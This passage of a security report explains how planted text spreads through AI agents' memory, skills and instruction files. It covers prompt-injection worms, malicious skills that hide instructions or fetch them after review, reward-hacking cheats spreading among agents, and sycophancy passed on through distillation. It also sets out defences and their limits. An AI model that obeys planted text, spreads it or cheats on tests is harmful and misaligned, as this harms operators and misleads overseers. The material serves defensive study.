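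Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, don't need to know the trait. They have one teacher generate data for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base on each, and record the weight changes. The trait should appear in every change to about the same degree, while the skills vary from task to task. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary around it, their estimate of the trait's direction is

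û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Suppose the trait contributes 1 to the average with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 5 with a variance of 4. If the two vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each contribution by its variance, which gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill. The defender then exaggerates the resulting direction in the model and sees what changes. The method recovered animal preferences without any labels, but it always returns some direction, even if there is no trait. A dormant backdoor might also stay inactive when exaggerated, unless the defender's tests happened to include the trigger.

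Madl found the same gap. A scan of the finished student could find traces of a preference for a single word. A tendency to agree with users' false claims, which appears only when a user makes one, passed to students at about 63 percent of the teacher's strength, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it. Madl warns that a clean scan is no evidence against such triggered behaviour, and recommends controlling which teachers and data are used in training.

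## Planted text in agents' memory, skills and instruction files

Unlike an inherited trait, planted text can pass from one agent to another without anyone training a model. The weights don't change, so scanning them would not reveal the text, and the defender has to check the agents' files.

### What an agent stores and rereads

A language model on its own remembers nothing between sessions. The software around it makes up for this by saving text and later loading it into the model's context, which is everything the model receives as input. OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own computers, has one file describing its personality and another with rules for its behaviour. It loads both every time it runs, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026). (VirusTotal is a service that scans files for malware.)

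| Stored text | Who usually writes it | When the agent rereads it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and instruction files | The operator | At the start of each session |
| Skills | Outside developers | When a task calls for them |
| Memory and notes | The agent | At the start of a session, or when they seem relevant |
| Scheduled task lists | The operator and the agent | At fixed intervals |
| Shared logs and shared memory | Several agents | While they work together |

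In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) built a tool that reads an agent's source code and traces which stored files can reach the model. In three open-source agent frameworks, it found 31 such files that the agent could also write to. Of these, 26 reached the model as part of the user's message and 5 as part of the system prompt.

Planted text worked better in the user's message, probably because models treat that message as a direct request. Zha and Wang give no figures for the difference. They consider scheduled task lists especially risky because these arrive in the user's message and the software rereads them automatically.

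### From planted text to a copy

Imagine a company's research assistant that reads web pages, keeps notes and posts to a chat channel it shares with other agents. Planted text could persist and spread as follows:

1. An attacker puts text where the assistant will read it, such as on a web page.
2. The assistant saves the text, or its own summary of it, in its notes.
3. The notes stay on disk, perhaps for weeks. The attacker may have taken the web page down by then.
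4. The software loads the notes into the model's context for a new task.
5. The model acts on the planted text, using whatever permissions the assistant has.
6. One of those actions is to post the text, or a version of it, in the shared channel. Another agent reads it, and the cycle starts again.

The first five steps make planted text persistent. The text is a self-reproducing payload only if it also causes the sixth step, so that the next agent receives text that can do the same.

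Zha and Wang reduce the dangerous part of this cycle to three events in order:

W(f, t_w) ≺ R(f, t_r) ≺ A(t_a)

An agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file, the software later loads that file into the model's context, and the model then takes a high-risk action. Each event is normal and permitted by itself. An ordinary permission system checks events one at a time, so it can't distinguish this sequence from everyday work.

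Whether a self-reproducing payload keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each affected agent reaches. If the average is below one, the spread dies out. This can be misleading when there are several kinds of agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each affected email assistant passes the text to 0.5 other assistants and 1.2 coding agents, and each affected coding agent passes it to 0.5 other coding agents and 0.3 assistants. Neither kind could sustain the spread alone. The growth factor for the two together is

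ρ = ½[(0.5 + 0.5) + √((0.5 − 0.5)² + 4 × 1.2 × 0.3)] = 1.1

so the number of affected agents grows by about 10 percent per round. Matsuoka works through a similar example, in which the growth factor starts at 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside contact and limiting what they store brings it down to 0.381. Those numbers are assumptions too, but they show why testing each kind of agent separately can miss an epidemic.

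### One-off injections and spreading habits

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads for some other purpose. For example, an email might make an agent forward a file. If the agent saves nothing, the attack ends with the session, and the attacker must supply the text again next time. A defender investigating this kind of one-off injection looks at what the agent read and did in that session. If the agent saved the injected text, the defender also has to search everything the agent stored.

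Behaviour can also spread among agents without a planted instruction to spread it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

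Agents working alone broke this rule 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams had a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

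Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments but included no request to copy it. The agents had an example that worked and, in the teams, a sign that the system approved. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for repeated text would have found nothing.

The habit of cheating did not carry over well through written notes. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, a gap that could be chance in groups of this size. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A planted instruction is more dangerous because its author can write it to survive in notes.

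Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Worms in the laboratory

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a text version called Morris II, in which a self-replicating prompt infected one language-model application after another. Another 2024 project, Prompt Infection, spread malicious instructions through direct messages between models. According to Zha and Wang, both relied on attacks written by hand, worked only in particular applications and could not persist from one session to the next.

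Their own experiments, published in May 2026, covered the whole cycle. They ran agents on the three frameworks in isolated test environments, connected to messaging services such as Slack and Telegram. After an account with no special privileges sent one message, the planted text passed through a chain of three agents on each framework with no further human action. It also spread unchanged from one framework to another.

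In another test, an agent that could only send messages and edit files passed the text to an agent that could run commands, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions. The attacker didn't need access to the second agent. Restricting only the agents that read outside material may therefore not prevent an attack, because they can pass the text to agents that aren't restricted.

The experiments show that the cycle works but give little evidence of how often. Zha and Wang report 100 percent compliance from two small pre-2026 models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't give the number of trials. A chain of three agents is also too short to measure whether spread would continue in a large population. The researchers withheld the names of the frameworks and the details of the attack while the developers worked on fixes, so outsiders can't yet repeat the tests.

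*ClawWorm*, an independent paper from 2026, demonstrated a worm on one agent platform. Matsuoka's review also lists a laboratory worm that used a language model to plan how to break into different machines and copy itself to them. Because that worm spread by exploiting computers, searching memory files for planted text would be the wrong defence against it.

### What has turned up outside the laboratory

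Malicious skills are common enough to be a practical problem. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that 6,637 of the 35,878 skills analyzed, or 18 percent of those submitted to the service, were classed as malicious. Of these, 62 percent contained no malicious code, only instructions in plain language, so a conventional malware scanner has little to find in them.

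The 18 percent figure probably overstates the share in circulation, because people tend to submit files they already suspect. The security company Snyk checked 3,984 skills from major marketplaces for *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, or about 2 percent. That is still a high rate for software that people install with a single command.

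Planted instruction files have appeared on users' machines too. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes one in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where someone starts them. The planted file contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. The company says its monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company could not determine how the file got there.

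Forever Security then tested similar files, and OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*. About half of Forever Security's customers had started a coding agent in their Downloads folder at some point. These are the company's own figures, and it sells a product that monitors agents. The file was reportedly meant to install malware. It is evidence that attackers plant instructions for agents, but not that those instructions copy themselves.

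### Whether any text has spread by itself

The closest public example of self-spreading text is a pair of skills that VirusTotal described in February 2026. One presents itself as a collective consciousness for agents. It directs the agent to recruit others, keeps a count of "infections", and adds a scheduled task that contacts the skill's website every four hours. VirusTotal thinks it is currently an art project or a social experiment.

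The other skill is a self-described benign "memetic virus". Its installer adds reminders to two of the files that OpenClaw loads on every run, so deleting the skill may not remove the reminders.

Both skills were written to spread or persist, and anyone could install them. But VirusTotal gives no count of affected agents. It also documents no case in which one agent passed the text to a second, which then passed it on. Such a case would confirm a self-reproducing payload.

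Malicious skills can also spread through copied code repositories, without depending on agents to reread and resend text. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public repositories carried a malicious kit in November. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies made with GitHub's own copying feature, and the attacker had used a stolen access token to reach another 20.

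A possible counterexample came in October 2026, when Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* that a malicious agent was looking for exposed language models and recruiting other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. The operation would count as self-spreading text only if the recruited agents received planted instructions and used them to recruit others, which the report's summary does not establish.

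Matsuoka found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, of a dormant implant leading all the way to destruction across many agents. Text could spread without destroying anything, so this finding doesn't rule out self-spreading text outside a laboratory. Such spread is unconfirmed but may have happened unnoticed, since an operator who doesn't record what each agent reads and writes would have little chance of seeing it.

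### Reviewing a skill before installing it

A defender's first chance to stop planted text is before it enters the agent's files. Skills are easier to review than weights because a person can read them. VirusTotal found that only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills hid their instructions from someone viewing the page. It recommends that reviewers read the whole raw file instead of the formatted page, and that scanners remove invisible characters before searching the text.

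Several companies offer automatic scanners. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports an independent test that found several ways past Cisco's scanner. The testers submitted changes to strengthen it. A passed scan shown on a marketplace page is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. One skill in the November campaign was still listed in a public registry, marked as having passed three independent audits.

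Scanners also raise false alarms. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran Nvidia's scanner on a small firm's own collection of 53 skills. The scanner advised against installing 15 of them, almost all official plugins from the agent's developer. About 2 percent of marketplace skills are malicious, so a scanner with that many false alarms would flag far more harmless skills than malicious ones. Churchill used only the scanner's static rules, with no language model to judge what each skill meant.

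A careful review can still fail if the skill fetches part of its instructions later, as AIR, the security company behind *Plugin4Shell*, demonstrated in June 2026. According to *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), AIR's skill contained nothing malicious. It referred the agent to a web page for setup instructions, as many legitimate skills do, but the page belonged to AIR rather than to the maker of the tool it described. AIR changed the page after the skill passed review.

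A reviewer can examine the package and, at most, what the web page contains at the time of review. When the agent runs later, it follows the package and whatever the page contains by then. Changing the page doesn't change the package's hash, so pinning the reviewed version doesn't help. The scanners that AIR tested examined only the package, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

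AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but the flaw exists whether or not that figure is accurate. The skill also looked popular because the repository that accepted it already had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

A marketplace could require skills to include their documentation so that the review covers it, or it could record a hash of each outside page and stop the agent if the page changes. Either rule would cause trouble whenever an honest developer updated a page. The operator can instead let the agent read the page but not install anything based on its contents.

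Pinning helps when the package itself changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign in which attackers copied existing skills and added malicious code later. A user who had pinned the clean version would not have received the new code. Users who had already installed the malicious version had to remove it themselves, even after the registry took it down.

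### Why matching exact text misses a paraphrase

Malware scanners often look for known byte sequences. This works partly because copies of a program must still run, so many of them share long identical stretches of code. But a language model responds to the meaning of text, so two versions of a planted instruction can have the same effect with hardly a phrase in common, and their hashes will differ.

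Agents routinely reword text when they summarise conversations, compress memories and rephrase messages before passing them on. To test whether this weakens planted instructions, Zha and Wang summarised, paraphrased and compressed planted text. Text they had optimised to survive rewording kept more of its ability to persist and spread than ordinary planted text did, but the exact wording was less likely to survive. They report the trend without figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even so, a defender should not rely on summaries to clean a memory, or on a list of known phrases to find what is left.

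A scanner can instead use a language model to describe what a skill would actually do, as VirusTotal does. This should be less sensitive to wording. But the model's input includes the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to influence the review. One malicious skill that VirusTotal found contained a passage assuring automated reviewers that the skill was safe.

### Watching instruction files for changes

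Once an operator has reviewed an agent's instruction files, the software can record a hash of each file and check before every session that the hashes still match. If a file has changed, the agent does not run until someone has looked at the change. This catches planted text whatever its wording, because the check detects any change, malicious or not. VirusTotal recommends that operators monitor instruction files and that the software not change them by default, as with the keys that control remote access to a server.

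The check would reveal the reminders left by the "memetic virus" skill even after the user had deleted the skill. An unexpected file, like the one in the Downloads folder, has no earlier hash to compare, so the baseline also has to list which instruction files should exist and where. David's simpler advice is never to start an agent in Downloads or in any folder you don't control.

Hash baselines suit files that rarely change, but they are of little use for notes and memory, which an agent may rewrite many times a day. As with a pinned plugin, a file that was already malicious when it was first hashed will keep passing the check.

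### Recording where each memory came from

For text that has to change, such as memory, the software can store with each entry the time it was written, its source, and a list of everything in the model's context at the time. The software must keep this record itself, because a model that has read planted text may misreport the source.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's web page on Monday and saves a note. On Friday it condenses the week's notes into a summary, and a month later it turns the summary into a skill. If the operator discovers that the web page was malicious and deletes the note, the summary and skill derived from it remain. The operator can find both if there is a record of what each entry came from.

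In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, skills and other stored state. They found plenty of work on stopping bad entries from getting in or taking effect, but little evidence on repairing what was later derived from an entry that did get in. They also point out that recovery is harder to prove than attack, because one successful path is enough to show that an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place from which the bad text could take effect again.

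Such records can soon mark too many entries as suspect. A cautious system marks an entry as tainted, meaning possibly influenced by an attacker, if any of its sources is tainted. Suppose 5 percent of entries come from outside sources and so count as tainted, and each summary draws on 20 entries chosen independently. The chance that a summary includes at least one tainted entry is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. After a few rounds of summarising, nearly everything in memory would be tainted, and the label would be of little use for judging any particular entry.

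### Limiting what reread text can cause

Chen and colleagues distinguish between whether an agent may store text and whether that text may influence its later actions. An agent may need to keep a supplier's email, for example, without treating it as an instruction. A defence based on this distinction doesn't have to recognise malicious text.

Zha and Wang first tried ordinary permissions on one framework:

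| What the agent may do | Planted text persists | Planted text spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Yes | Yes |
| Write files but not send messages | Yes | No |
| Send messages but not write files | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Only the last setting stopped both, and an agent restricted that far could not do its normal work. Their alternative, a temporal re-entry defence called RTW-A, lets the agent keep its abilities but limits the order in which it can use them. Its central rule is

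Tainted(f) ∧ R(f) ∧ HighCap ⇒ deny

Here R(f) is a read that gives the model the contents of file f. HighCap means the agent can currently take high-risk actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing its own instruction files. If f is tainted, the software blocks the read. An ordinary program may still check the file and report a limited result, such as whether its format is valid, because the planted text never reaches the model.

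The model's reads of a file must all come before the first tainted write to that file. The sequence read, read, write is safe. In the sequence read, write, read, the software blocks the last read because it could bring back the attacker's text.

The full defence applies different rules to different kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identity and policy files | The running agent can't change them |
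| Ordinary files | The model can't read a tainted file while it can take high-risk actions |
| Long-term memory | New entries wait in a separate store until they pass fixed checks |
| Emails, web pages and other agents' messages | The model can read them, but high-risk actions are then off-limits or need approval |

The fourth rule covers text arriving from outside for the first time, when there is no earlier write for the software to detect. The model can still summarise or classify this text, but it regains its full abilities only after the software clears the model's context or an outside check approves the text.

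Zha and Wang prove that no attacker-controlled text can complete the cycle of writing, rereading and high-risk action under this defence. The proof assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read and every high-risk action, that taint labels never get lost, and that the model can't remove them. If these assumptions hold, the forbidden sequence is impossible almost by definition, so the defence's practical value depends on whether a real system can meet them. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can open files through a route the software doesn't monitor.

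Planted text could also spread if a user approves requests without reading them. The written policy lets a person approve a high-risk action after the model has read outside text, whereas the proof treats such actions as blocked.

In tests, the defence blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They say it did not disrupt legitimate work, but they published no measurements of speed or of how many ordinary tasks still succeeded. They applied it to only one of the three frameworks and did not report testing it against an adaptive attacker.

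These rules could considerably limit what agents can do. An email assistant that reads and answers messages from strangers would need approval for each reply, or an outside check to clear the incoming message first, because sending a message counts as a high-risk action. A coding agent that made notes after reading a web page could not reread them the next morning while it was able to run commands. Zha and Wang acknowledge that structured memory is less expressive than free notes and accept this trade-off. An operator would also need software that supports these restrictions, which today's agents may lack.

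### Quarantining shared memory

Shared memory needs separate attention because one planted entry can reach every agent that reads it, even if no agent copies it. Matsuoka argues more generally that a widely used skill or memory can affect a whole population of agents even if nothing passes between them.

Quarantine keeps new entries where the agents can't load them until something outside the model has checked them. In Zha and Wang's version, an entry must fit a fixed format, come from a permitted source, apply only to a permitted set of users or tasks, carry limited authority and have an expiry date. The format doesn't allow commands or standing instructions, so an entry telling agents to contact a website each morning would fail, but one recording that a customer prefers morning deliveries could pass.

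Agents may copy a bad entry even when it is labelled as rejected. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and the shared record showed nearly all the rest as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In the networks, they held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, against 30 percent without them. These agents were copying an example, not following a planted instruction, but the result is still a good reason to remove a suspect entry from view instead of only labelling it.

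An operator who finds planted text in a shared store also has to check the agents that read it, because any of them may have saved a version in its own notes and could write it back after the operator cleans the store. Restoring a backup can also bring the text back if the backup was made after the text was planted. Matsuoka notes that agents with access to the backups could damage those too, so no agent should hold the recovery credentials.
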